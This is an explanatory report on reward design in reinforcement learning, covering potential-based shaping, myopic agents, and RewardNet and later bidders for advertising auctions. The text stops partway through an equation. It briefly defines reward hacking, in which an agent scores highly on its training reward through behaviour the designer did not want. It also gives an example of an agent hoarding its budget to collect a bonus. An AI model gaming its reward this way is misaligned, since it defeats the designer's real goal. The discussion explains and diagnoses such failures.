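# Learned rewards and immediate rewards in reinforcement learning: when agents get stuck and when a learned reward helps

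## Rewards, returns and the ways an agent can get stuck

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent may control a robot arm, bid in advertising auctions or write text. At each step it receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment then produces a new state and a number, the reward. The designer supplies the reward instead of specifying the right action for every situation. The learning algorithm then changes the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward.

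Designers can obtain that reward in two ways. The simpler way is to train the agent on the number that the environment, or a formula the designer wrote, gives at each step. The other is to use a learned reward, where the designer fits a model, usually a neural network, to data such as past results or human judgements and trains the agent on the model's output. The two can lead to different behaviour even when the designer judges the finished agent by the same measure, the task reward. Agents do badly for quite different reasons, and whether a learned reward helps depends largely on the reason.

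### The basic quantities

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard definitions. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The immediate reward is the number the agent receives for a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete run, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. Designers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives seven steps later counts for about 7.

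The value function gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. The Q-value gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action in that state and then follows the policy. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state's value, which measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would achieve on average. Under the best possible policy, no action has a positive advantage, and the best action has an advantage of zero.

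The Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of Q-values. After each step, it moves one entry part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The effect of a distant reward therefore spreads backwards through the table by roughly one state per visit.

The agent learns only from what it tries, so it has to divide its effort between exploitation (taking the action that currently looks best) and exploration (trying actions of uncertain value). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest method, the ε-greedy rule, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best action it knows. An agent that only exploits may get stuck with inferior behaviour, but exploring too much wastes time and, in a physical system, may do damage.

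### Two senses of "myopic"

An agent can be myopic because its objective ignores future rewards. This is the textbook sense, and it corresponds to a discount factor of 0. Such an agent can still maximize its total reward if its actions affect only the immediate reward. In most tasks, actions also affect which rewards are available later, so taking the largest immediate reward may prevent the agent from getting a larger one.

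Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, demonstrates the effect in a small teaching example. The agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1, and entering either of two pits gives −10 and ends the episode. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95, Q-learning reached the best possible undiscounted return, 9.3. With a discount factor of 0, it never solved the task and finished with a return of −6.1, because the goal reward raised the value only of moves that led directly into the goal.

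In the other sense, early rewards dominate what the agent learns, even though the designer has set a discount factor close to 1 and the return gives later rewards nearly full weight. The agent finds nearby rewards first and often, so its estimates rise for the actions that produced them. It repeats those actions and gathers little experience of anything else. It settles into a local optimum, a policy that small changes make worse even though a better policy exists. Raising the discount factor does not help, because the agent's objective is already far-sighted.

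*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) also calls exploration myopic if the agent values an action only for its immediate payoff or for what it immediately reveals. An action that offers neither may still be worth taking because it leads to a state where the agent can learn something. Random dithering, such as ε-greedy exploration, seldom takes enough of these actions in a row to reach a distant reward.

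### A budget of 2

This example, with invented numbers, shows what an agent without foresight gives up. Suppose an agent has a budget of 2. An item worth 3 is on sale now, and an item worth 10 goes on sale at the next step. Each costs 2, so the agent can buy only one. Its reward is the worth of the item it buys, with no discounting.

An agent that looks one step ahead buys, because buying gives an immediate reward of 3 and waiting gives 0. But waiting has the higher full return, 10 compared with 3. These returns are the Q-values, so buying has an advantage of −7 and waiting has an advantage of 0. With a discount factor γ, waiting is worth 10γ, so it is still better under fairly heavy discounting, as long as γ is above 0.3.

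A designer who cannot give the agent more foresight can try to change the reward. Adding an extra reward to the original one is called reward shaping, and it risks changing which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which the agent got a bonus for visiting places where it was bad at predicting what would happen next. The agent could end up in front of a screen of flashing random images, which never become predictable.

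Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that avoid this danger. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The original and new rewards have the same optimal policies because the intermediate potentials cancel along a path. For example, if γ = 1 and a path passes through states with potentials 0, 3 and 6, the added rewards are 3 and 3, and their sum is the last potential minus the first. With discounting, the sum over T steps is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. The first state's term is the same for every policy. If the last state's term vanishes, shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

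Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual conditions under which potential-based shaping preserves the best policies. In tasks without an end, γ must be below 1 and the potential must be bounded. In tasks that end, the potential should be 0 in every final state. Otherwise, as Forbes and colleagues explain, a leftover term depends on where the agent finishes, which the agent can influence. Conversely, if a designer knows nothing about the environment, the potential form is the only added reward sure to preserve the best policies, apart from a rescaling of the original reward.

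### An ideal reward, and what it costs

The theorem allows any potential, but Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function, which gives the return the best policy can obtain from each state. In the budget example, that value is 10 at the start, 10 after waiting (the budget is intact and the better item is on sale) and 0 once the money or the time has run out.

| Choice | Immediate reward | Potential after | Potential before | Shaped reward |
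|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step: buy | 3 | 0 | 10 | −7 |
| First step: wait | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Second step, budget intact: buy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Second step, budget intact: pass | 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Buying now scores 3 + 0 − 10 = −7 and waiting scores 0 + 10 − 10 = 0, so even the greedy agent waits, then buys at the second step. The shaped rewards equal the advantages, so they already account for later rewards and the agent doesn't need to look ahead.

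Building that reward requires a value function the agent doesn't have. Computing that function exactly requires an accurate model of the environment, a state description that includes everything relevant and enough computing power. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of backgammon, which has about 10^20 states. Solving for the game's optimal values would have taken thousands of years on the computers of the time.

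A rough estimate can be useful. If the designer puts the value of an unspent budget at v instead of 10, the greedy agent compares 3 with v, so any estimate above 3 is good enough. The original experiments on shaping used such estimates. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that one potential for a grid world was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because a move in the intended direction succeeded about 80% of the time. In a harder grid, where the agent had to visit several places in order, an estimate based on the number already visited sped up learning.

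The effect of an error in the potential depends on the agent. A far-sighted learner may learn more slowly with a poor potential, but the error doesn't change which policy is best. A greedy agent chooses using only the immediate shaped reward, so it goes back to taking the item worth 3 if the unspent budget is estimated at 2.

Sutton and Barto advise against putting prior knowledge in the reward. A chess program should earn reward for winning but not for capturing pieces, or it may learn to capture pieces and lose. They recommend putting such hints in the initial value function instead. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent receiving potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent whose Q-values start out higher by the potential. For table-based learners, potential-based shaping is therefore consistent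 with Sutton and Barto's advice, even though it changes the reward.

A recent theorem approaches the ideal reward from the other side. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, studied agents that observe only part of the state and must remember the rest. Their theorem, "Dense rewards need no lookahead", has two conditions:

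- Any simple automaton that reproduces the task's returns must also keep track of everything in the history that the task requires the agent to remember.
- No potential-based addition could raise the return of an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

Under both conditions, that greedy agent is already optimal. The proof uses the construction in the table, where shaping with the optimal value function turns the immediate reward into the advantage and so makes the greedy agent optimal. If no shaping can improve on the original reward, the original must already be as good. The result depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The budget example does not meet that condition, because shaping raises the greedy agent's return from 3 to 10. The theorem also covers only the planning problem and does not establish whether a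 given learning algorithm will find the greedy policy.

A "dense" reward usually means one that arrives at many steps, and a "sparse" reward one that arrives rarely or only at the end. Experiments by Malegaonkar and colleagues show why frequency is a poor guide to whether a reward helps. Their agents had to discover an invisible path across a grid, and any step off the path reset their position. With a reward only at the goal, agents using one type of network succeeded in 16% of test episodes. Adding a small reward for each step of real progress raised that to 75%. Adding equally frequent rewards for re-entering squares the agent already knew lowered it to 7%, even though the best policy was unchanged.

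### Four causes of a bad policy

With a **wrong objective**, the best policy under the reward as written differs from what the designer wanted. Better learning does not fix this and may well make it worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on the training reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The discount factor is part of the objective, so a discount factor of 0 is also wrong if the designer cares about the long run.

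**Failed exploration** means that the agent never comes across the better behaviour. If a task takes 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong option, and the only reward comes at the end, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves a general version of this result for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning. If only a correct final result is rewarded, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the policy does not change until the agent happens to complete a correct path. With informative rewards at each step, the number of attempts grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

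An agent can get stuck when it has reached a good outcome but has not worked out which earlier actions caused it. This is the **credit assignment** problem. When the only reward comes at the end of a long episode, it follows good and bad actions alike, so the agent may need a great many episodes to tell them apart.

**An agent too limited to plan.** The one-step buyer in the budget example is too limited to plan if it has the right objective but cannot look further ahead. An agent can also be limited by its memory. In the invisible-path task, a bonus for visiting new places raised the success rate of the network mentioned above from 16% to 56%. The same bonus cut the success rate of a network without memory from about 6% to almost nothing, because visiting new squares is of little use to an agent that cannot remember them.

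These causes can produce identical behaviour, so watching the agent is not enough to tell them apart. A designer can test whether the reward is wrong by computing the best policy under the reward as written and comparing it with what the agent does. If the best policy also misbehaves, the reward is wrong. If it does what the designer wanted, the problem is exploration, credit assignment or the agent's own limits.

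Jueng ran this test on the teaching grid, after changing the reward for a pit from −10 to +5. In all ten runs the agent learned to walk into a pit, even though the goal still had the higher return. The nearest pit is four steps away, so with γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.1 for each of the first three steps, its return is about 4.0. The goal is eight steps away and returns 6.38. Jueng at first took the behavior for reward hacking, but the agent missed the goal because the pit is closer and ends the episode. Every training episode finished in a pit, so the agent had no experience of the goal to learn from and learned a short-sighted policy despite its far-sighted objective.

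With the pit worth +20, all ten runs again ended in a pit, and this time the computed best policy also went there, for a return of 16.86. The best policy switches to ending in a pit once the pit reward rises above 7.774. The agent's behaviour looks the same on either side of that value, but ending in a pit is a learning problem below it and the result of a mistake in the reward above it.

Neural networks got stuck in a similar way on the invisible-path task. Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty, 1/128, for each step off the path. This did not change the best policy, because a perfect agent never leaves the path. Yet the success rate of all six network types fell to zero. The agents stayed on squares they had found to be safe until time ran out. A novelty bonus raised the stronger networks' success rates back to between 55% and 60%, and it worked even when it was only about a third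 the size of the penalty. This fits a failure of exploration and is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents were weighing the penalty correctly.

Further checks are needed to tell the remaining causes apart. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) computes the return an agent would get if it made perfect use of its experience so far. Any gap between that return and the best possible one must come from exploration. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a similar check for agents built on neural networks, to distinguish those that never found good behaviour from those that found it but failed to learn from it.

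The main test is often impractical because nobody can compute the best policy for most interesting tasks. A partial substitute is to look for any policy, such as a human expert's, that scores higher than the agent on the reward as written. Finding one proves that the agent is stuck, but it does not prove that the reward is sound, because a third policy might score even higher and behave badly.

### Where learned rewards come from

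Designers have drawn learned rewards from four main sources. The first is the agent's own best past returns, which RewardNet, a system for advertising auctions, uses to score each bid. The second is a model that predicts an episode's return, which reward redistribution uses to move a late reward back to the actions that produced it. The third is the learned reward's measured effect on the task reward, which designers use to keep changes that make the trained agent perform better. The fourth is judgements from people or another AI system about which behaviour is better, which are used to train a reward model. The shaping theorem directly covers only potential-based rewards added to the task reward. Bahrpeyma points out that a learned reward that replaces the task reward, as models of human preference generally do, lacks the theorem's guarantee unless someone separately proves a link between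 the learned reward and the task reward.

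## Bidding for advertisements under a daily budget

Advertising auctions are a large-scale version of the budget example, because money spent on one advertising space cannot buy a better one later in the day. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions its advertising spaces within milliseconds, and software bids on behalf of advertisers. Each showing of an advertisement is called an impression. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Budget Constrained Bidding by Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, built such a bidder at Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company. They trained one version on the immediate reward and another on a learned reward, then evaluated both by the same task reward.

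### The auction and the bidder

The exchange runs a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The value of an impression, v, is usually the predicted chance that the user will click or buy. The advertiser sets a daily budget, and the bidder tries to win as much total value as it can within that budget.

A bidder that knew the whole day in advance could bid v/λ for every impression, where v is the impression's value and λ is a fixed number. It would win whenever v/λ was at least the highest rival bid, c, which is the same as v/c being at least λ. So λ is the minimum value per unit of money that the bidder accepts. If λ is too low, the bids are high and the budget runs out early, while a λ that is too high leaves money unspent. The best setting, λ*, makes the budget last just to the end of the day.

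*HALO* (Dong, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single fixed multiplier falls short of the best possible selection of impressions by less than the value of the most valuable impression. In their example, a bidder with a budget of 4 faces three impressions worth 4, 3 and 2, at prices of 3, 2 and 1. The fixed multiplier buys the second and third, which give the most value for money, for a total value of 5. Buying the first and third would have given 6. Over a day with hundreds of thousands of impressions, a loss of that kind hardly matters.

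Nobody knows λ* until the day is over, because traffic and rival bids keep changing. Wu and colleagues therefore trained an agent to correct λ during the day, which they divided into 96 steps of 15 minutes. At each step the agent changes λ by −8%, −3%, −1%, 0%, 1%, 3% or 8%, then bids v/λ until the next step. Doubling λ takes about nine 8% increases in a row, or more than two hours.

The agent's state is seven numbers: the time step, the remaining budget, the number of adjustments left, the rate of spending, the cost per thousand impressions, the share of auctions won and the value won in the last step. A table of Q-values covering every combination of these would be far too large, so Wu and colleagues used a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The agent explored with the ε-greedy rule, taking mostly random actions at first (ε = 0.9) and few by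 the end (ε = 0.05).

They also used a property of the auction to check the network's estimates. Each step has one best λ, so the Q-values of the seven adjustments, ordered from −8% to 8%, should rise to a single peak and then fall. If the estimates have more than one peak, the agent acts at random at least half the time.

The immediate reward for a step is the total value of the impressions won in those 15 minutes.

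### How a sound objective produced a bad bidder

Wu and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so a click late in the evening counts as much as one just after midnight. The immediate rewards then add up to the value won over the whole day, which is the task reward. This total also reflects all the value lost by overspending, because an agent with no money left wins nothing for the rest of the day.

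The earlier test for a wrong objective is practical here because λ* can be computed from the values and prices in a full day's auction records. A bidder using λ* gets close to the highest possible sum of immediate rewards and also does what the advertiser wants. If an agent trained on those rewards does far worse, the problem is its learning rather than the objective.

Wu and colleagues nevertheless criticise the immediate reward for ignoring the budget, as do Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022) in *Real-time Bidding Strategy in Display Advertising*. The criticism is fair for the reward of a single step but does not apply to the return, because the budget limits which later rewards the agent can collect.

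Cutting λ by 8% raises every bid by about 9%, so the agent wins more impressions in the next 15 minutes and receives a larger immediate reward. Early in training, the network's estimates of later value are close to noise, so the immediate reward dominates the updates, and the Q-values for cutting λ rise.

The agent then cuts λ more often, and ten cuts of 8% raise its bids to 2.3 times their starting level. The budget may be gone by the morning, after which every action earns 0. Most of the agent's experience of the evening now comes from days on which it had already spent its money, so it cannot learn what it could have bought then with money left. To find out, it would have to limit its spending for dozens of steps in a row, which occasional random actions seldom achieve. The agent also never receives a negative reward for overspending.

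The problem was probably credit assignment as well as exploration. With ε at 0.9, the agent acted mostly at random in its first days, so its increases and cuts to λ roughly cancelled. On some of those days the money should have lasted into the evening. The agent's memory of 100,000 steps holds about a thousand simulated days, so it would have kept those records for some time. The data therefore included late rewards, but the agent had to learn their effect backward through its estimates for many earlier steps. Wu and colleagues infer the trap from how the agent spent its money and do not track the Q-values for cutting λ during training.

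### Scoring an action by its best day

Wu and colleagues replaced the reward for a step with the result of a whole day. The new reward for taking action a in state s is the highest return the agent has yet achieved on any day when it took a in s:

r(s, a) = max over e in E(s, a) of [r₁(e) + r₂(e) + … + r_T(e)].

Here E(s, a) is the set of past episodes that contain this state and action, and r_t(e) is the immediate reward at step t of episode e. The formula takes the maximum so that a good action does not lose credit because of mistakes the agent made at other times that day.

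The effect is easy to see in the earlier budget example, with an item worth 3 now and one worth 10 at the next step. Once the agent has tried every course of action, the rewards are:

| Choice | Immediate reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| First step: buy | 3 | 3 |
| First step: wait | 0 | 10 |
| Second step, budget intact: buy | 10 | 10 |
| Second step, budget intact: pass | 0 | 0 |
| Second step, budget spent | 0 | 3 |

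An agent that looks one step ahead compares 3 with 10 and waits. A deep Q-network with a discount factor of 1 adds up the rewards and also waits, because waiting and then buying gives 10 + 10 = 20, while buying at once gives 3 + 3 = 6.

However, the new reward can change the order of the worse policies. Waiting and then buying nothing has a true return of 0, which is worse than buying at once, yet its new rewards add up to 10. Potential-based shaping keeps all policies in their original order under the conditions set out earlier, but this reward only keeps the best policy first. An agent that stops learning halfway may therefore have moved toward a worse policy.

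The new reward also depends on what the agent has already done. Waiting scores 0 until the agent has waited and then bought the better item at least once. The reward helps the agent learn more from a good day it has already had, but it cannot guide the agent to a result it has never reached.

To compute these scores, the program keeps a dictionary that stores numbers for pairs of state and action. After each simulated day, it adds up the immediate rewards and replaces the stored number for each of that day's pairs if the total is higher. An advertising platform generates too many pairs to store them all, so when the dictionary is full, the program drops the entries it has used least often and least recently. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, RewardNet, to predict the stored number from the state and action. RewardNet and the Q-network train at the same time, and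 the Q-network learns from RewardNet's predictions instead of the immediate reward.

### What the theorem guarantees

RewardNet replaces the original reward, so the shaping theorem does not cover it. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for deterministic environments in which every episode has T steps and starts in the same state. In these environments, any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the immediate reward.

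Let V* be the highest possible return. No score can exceed V*, so the new rewards in an episode add up to at most T × V*. A policy that is optimal under the immediate reward reaches this limit, because it produces the same episode every time and each action in that episode has a score of V*. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward must therefore also receive V* at every step. An action with that score belongs to some best possible episode. It must be the best action in its state, because a better one would have improved that episode. So the policy takes the best action at every step, and its return is V*.

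The argument assumes that the scores are already final and that a best possible episode has been recorded. It shows where the agent should end up if its exploration succeeds, but not whether the exploration will succeed.

The guarantee no longer holds when rewards are random. In a variant of the budget example invented for this report, the first item is worth 12 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Its average worth is 1.2, far below the certain 10 from waiting. But after the first win, the dictionary holds a score of 12 for buying, and later losses never lower it, so the agent prefers to buy. More experience makes this mistake more likely, since the chance of at least one win is 10% after one attempt and 90% after 22. An average of the returns would have settled near 1.2.

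Wu and colleagues describe live auctions as highly unpredictable, but replaying recorded auctions removes some of the chance involved. The same bids on the same recorded day always win the same impressions. In their main dataset, the rewards are predicted clicks, so they do not depend on whether a particular user happened to click.

Traffic still varies from day to day. On a busy day, even an agent that bids badly may win a lot of value, and every action it took that day keeps the high score. How much this misleads the agent depends on how well the seven numbers in the state distinguish busy days from quiet ones, which the experiment did not examine.

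### Results with each reward

The main dataset comes from a large Chinese e-commerce advertising platform and covers 2 billion impressions over ten days in January 2018. Wu and colleagues trained on the first seven days and tested on the last three. They measured performance as R/R*, where R is the value the agent won and R* is the value a bidder would have won with λ*. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as the best fixed λ chosen in hindsight.

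The agent trained with RewardNet reached 0.893 within a small number of training steps. The agent trained on the immediate reward got stuck at 0.418.

Wu and colleagues also plotted a typical day. The agent trained on the immediate reward collected large rewards in the early steps and exhausted its budget. The agent trained with RewardNet spread its rewards over the day much as the bidder using λ* did. The trap would produce this pattern, so the plot makes the explanation more convincing than the two scores alone would.

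Wu and colleagues also tested the whole bidding system, Deep Reinforcement Learning to Bid (DRLB), which combines RewardNet with the adjustments to λ and the modified exploration rule. They compared it with three other methods on 500 campaigns. One kept λ fixed, another slowed or sped up spending according to how much time and money remained, and the third, RLB, was an earlier reinforcement learning system that used a model of market prices to choose a bid for each impression.

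DRLB averaged 0.924, against 0.807 for the pacing rule, 0.791 for RLB and 0.526 for the fixed λ. Its lead was largest when λ started far from the right value. When the starting λ was at least 80% too low, DRLB scored 0.878, while the others scored between 0.430 and 0.525. When λ started less than 20% too low, RLB scored slightly higher than DRLB, at 0.965 against 0.953.

The agent trained on the immediate reward did worse (0.418) than the average bidder that never adjusted λ (0.526). The two numbers come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that learning from the immediate reward made the bidder worse.

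On iPinYou, a public dataset from a Chinese advertising company, DRLB won 1,602 clicks against RLB's 1,536, an increase of 4.3%. It did better on five of the nine campaigns, equally well on one and worse on three. Two campaigns supplied 61 of the 66 extra clicks. Wu and colleagues note that DRLB tended to lose where the software predicted clicks poorly, which makes sense because its bids are proportional to those predictions. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RewardNet, because DRLB also differs from its rivals in other ways.

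### Comparisons the experiment left out

Wu and colleagues directly compare RewardNet with one alternative, the raw immediate reward. In a footnote, they mention another common remedy, which is to subtract a penalty proportional to the money spent. They did not test it because finding the right penalty takes a lot of work.

The theory of the auction indicates a penalty of λ* in reward for each unit of money spent. An impression then contributes v − λ*c, which is positive exactly when v/c is above λ*. An agent that maximised this reward at every step, without looking ahead, would buy the same impressions as the best fixed bidder. In the budget example, any penalty between 1.5 and 5 per unit of money makes the first item unprofitable and keeps the second profitable.

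The designer does not know λ* for the coming day, but one way Wu and colleagues set the agent's starting λ was to use the previous day's value, which could also have served as a first guess at the penalty. In 43 of the 500 campaigns, however, the starting λ was at least 80% too low, so the guess would have been poor there. A tuned penalty might have closed much of the gap between 0.418 and 0.893, or it might have failed in the same campaigns where DRLB did best.

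A comparison with plain Monte Carlo returns is also missing. In that method, the agent learns the average return that followed an action, without taking a maximum or relying on its own estimates for the next state. RewardNet attaches the day's result directly to every step and also favours the best day over the average one. The first change alone might have freed the agent from the trap, and it would not have created the problem with gambles.

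The maximum may have played only a small part. The dictionary stores scores for individual states, and a state includes quantities such as the remaining budget, which rarely repeat exactly. The published procedure has no step for grouping similar states. If most entries come from a single day, there are seldom two totals to take the maximum of, and RewardNet, which minimises squared error, mostly averages over similar situations. The system may then have been closer in practice to Monte Carlo learning than its formula suggests.

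Wu and colleagues report only one trained model for each reward, so they don't show how much the scores vary between runs. The gap between 0.893 and 0.418 is wide enough that it is unlikely to be ordinary noise. But a deep Q-network can fail in one run and succeed in the next, and repeated runs would have shown how often the immediate reward leads to the trap.

### An independent test on iPinYou

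Liu and colleagues later compared several rewards in another bidder, FAB. DRLB nudges λ up or down, whereas FAB sets a new multiplier from a continuous range in each time slot. They tested four rewards on one advertiser from iPinYou, with budgets of one half and one sixteenth of the total cost of its recorded impressions. The first reward was the number of actual clicks in the slot, and the second the number of predicted clicks. The third came from a neural network like RewardNet.

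The fourth reward compared FAB with a fixed linear bidder in the same slot. FAB received 0.005 for at least as many clicks at a lower cost, and 0.001 for at least as many clicks at the same or a higher cost. It lost 0.0025 for fewer clicks at a lower cost, and 0.005 for fewer clicks at the same or a higher cost.

| Reward | Clicks won, half budget | Clicks won, one-sixteenth budget |
|---|---|---|
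| Actual clicks | 445 | 271 |
| Predicted clicks | 443 | 258 |
| Neural network | 420 | 231 |
| Comparison with a fixed bidder | 452 | 276 |

The neural network came last with both budgets. This is weak evidence against RewardNet, because Liu and colleagues fitted their network to the reward of each time step, whereas RewardNet predicts the return of a whole day. They blame the poor result on this difference. But their test shows that replacing a simple reward with a neural network does not in itself help, and that a network designed for one bidder may not suit another.

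The results for predicted clicks are more relevant to the trap. With half the full budget, this reward was almost as good as the best one. With a sixteenth of the budget, it won 258 clicks, against 276 for the best reward, and Liu and colleagues report that the agent spent too much early and missed later impressions. Wu and colleagues described the same behaviour, but here the loss is about 7% instead of more than half. Perhaps FAB loses less because it can change its bids sharply from one slot to the next, without having to reverse a long series of small cuts. The trap seems to depend on the learner and the size of the budget as well as on the reward.

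The best reward in the table was the hand-written one, which accounts for cost and is negative when the agent does worse than a simple rival. Rewarding actual clicks worked slightly better than rewarding predicted clicks, even though actual clicks are much rarer. With one advertiser and gaps of a few clicks, the order of the top three could easily change.

Liu and colleagues also ran complete systems on four advertisers with four budgets each. DRLB won more clicks than RLB in all 16 cases, a more consistent lead than in the original paper, but FAB won the most clicks in 13 of them. Their description of DRLB's reward is ambiguous. In one passage it is the highest return of a whole day, but in another they attribute some of DRLB's results to using predicted clicks as the immediate reward. The lead over RLB is therefore stronger evidence for the whole system than for RewardNet.

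### Reward design in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems mostly learn from recorded auctions, because experimenting in live auctions wastes advertisers' money. *DRIVE* (2026) describes live exploration as prohibitively risky. Designers have also become more interested in what happens when a learned score is wrong.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses a learned model to redistribute rewards within short periods. Even among its top advertisers, fewer than one click in a hundred leads to a conversion, meaning a purchase or another desired action. A good bid therefore usually earns nothing, while an ordinary one occasionally earns a reward by chance. *EBaReT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups eight consecutive steps into a "bag" and divides their total reward among them, giving more to steps that resemble expert bidding. A separate network scores this resemblance after training on examples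 generated from the theoretically best bidding formula.

The total for each bag stays the same, so a lucky conversion cannot inflate the score of a whole day as it could with RewardNet's maximum. But the method can only correct timing within a bag, so it cannot move credit from the evening back to a morning decision to save money.

Li and colleagues tested the system with and without this redistribution over seven periods of simulated auctions. Results were better with redistribution in four periods, nearly the same in one and worse in two. On average, redistribution raised conversions by about 2.6%. Removing the expert examples and everything built on them had a much larger effect, lowering the average from 36.5 to 31.4. In a week of live tests, the complete system won 13.46% more conversions than the existing bidder, but most of that gain probably came from parts other than the redistributed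 reward.

Alibaba's more recent approach is closer to RewardNet because it also scores a whole day. In *Enhancing Generative Auto-Bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) train an evaluator on recorded days to predict the value won from the pattern of spending. A second network, the planner, produces a spending plan for the day, and a controller turns it into bids. The planner is then trained to produce plans that the evaluator scores higher.

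A planner trained in this way may find plans that the evaluator overrates, because nothing like them appears in the records. Mou and colleagues address this danger with three limits:

- The evaluator's score may change only gradually as the plan changes. They derive the permitted rate from the auction, using the highest value available per unit of cost.
- When they ask the planner for a result that occurs in the records, its plans must stay close to the recorded ones.
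- The plans may change only gradually as they ask for better results.

They prove that the gap between a planner's score and its true performance is bounded by the evaluator's error on recorded days plus terms that these limits keep small. The designer can therefore judge roughly how far to trust the learned reward, which neither RewardNet nor its theorem allows. However, the limits also keep the planner from moving far from what bidders have already tried.

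In 19 days of live tests on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, the system increased sales by about 3% over a method that generated plans without an evaluator. It also did 3.3% better than a bidder that used the same kind of network as the planner but only imitated recorded days. In separate live tests, requiring plans to stay close to the records increased sales by 1.1%, and limiting how fast plans may change increased them by 1.8%. Without these two limits, some of the planner's proposals spent far too much and others left much of the budget unused. The gains are small, but the tests are stronger evidence than a score on recorded data because they involved thousands of advertisers and compared finished bidders in real auctions.

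*Generative Auto-bidding with Value-Guided Explorations* (2025) uses a learned estimate of value to choose which new actions to explore, and *SEGB* (2026) uses one to improve a bidder from recorded data alone.

Dong and colleagues at the shopping platform Shopee avoid designing a reward. They simulate many days, each with a fixed multiplier, and record each day's spending. That day's multiplier would have been the right choice for a budget equal to the amount spent. For example, an attempt that overspends a budget of 100 by 50 is a correct example for a budget of 150. A network learns from these examples which multiplier suits each budget.

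This method learns from every day, while RewardNet keeps only the best day for each action. The method works because the auction has a simple, known solution, which few other tasks have. In simulated auctions with the standard budgets, it won an average of 43.8 conversions, compared with 34.2 for the best of eight other methods, and spent 99% of its budget.

In a broader comparison, *Autobidding Arena*, Pudovikov, Khirianova and colleagues (2025) ran classical bidding rules and four reinforcement learning systems in the same simulated auctions. Well-tuned classical rules did better than the learned bidders, which is a reason for caution about reinforcement learning in this field. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because they tuned the classical rules for each goal but mostly took the learned bidders' settings from the original papers.

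CBRL, whose reward subtracts a penalty for breaking its cost limits, did best among the learned bidders, winning about 15,600 clicks against about 12,800 for DRLB and about 12,400 for RLB. It also paid the least per click, 0.42 against 0.79 for DRLB. These results fit the case for the cost penalty that Wu and colleagues left untested, although CBRL differs from DRLB in many other ways. Pudovikov and colleagues describe DRLB's reward as the total number of advertisements shown, so their version probably did not include RewardNet's central idea.

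## Rewards tuned to agents with limited foresight

Wu and colleagues decided in advance that RewardNet should score an action by its best outcome. A designer can also choose a reward by testing different ones on the agent and keeping the one with which it earns the most task reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg developed this idea in papers from 2009 onwards and named it the optimal reward problem.

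### One reward for the designer, another for the agent

In the optimal reward problem, the designer keeps the task reward for judging behaviour and may give the agent a different reward to collect. In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, stated the problem as a search for the parameters θ that maximise

U(θ) = the long-run average task reward per step when the agent acts on the reward R(·; θ).

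U depends on the agent as well as the environment, so the best reward for one agent may be a bad one for another.

An agent with unlimited knowledge and computing power gains nothing from replacing the task reward with a different one, because it already finds the policy that maximizes the task reward. A limited agent falls short of that maximum, so a different reward may bring it closer.

In the budget example, the one-step buyer takes the item worth 3 and misses the item worth 10. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 4 for every step on which the agent still has its money. The agent now waits at the first step, because 4 is more than 3, and buys at the second, because 10 is more than 4. Its task reward rises from 3 to 10.

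Suppose a far-sighted agent receives the same bonus over a day of ten steps, and the better item is on sale only at the second step. Buying that item brings 4 + 10 = 14, but never buying anything brings 40, so the agent keeps its money and earns no task reward. A reward tuned to a limited agent can therefore become the wrong objective if the designer later improves the agent's foresight.

### Adjusting a shallow planner's reward

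Sorg and colleagues first applied a gradient method to agents that plan. Such an agent has a model of its environment and works out the consequences of its actions d steps ahead:

Q₀(s, a) = R(s, a)

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of max over b of Q_{d−1}(s′, b).

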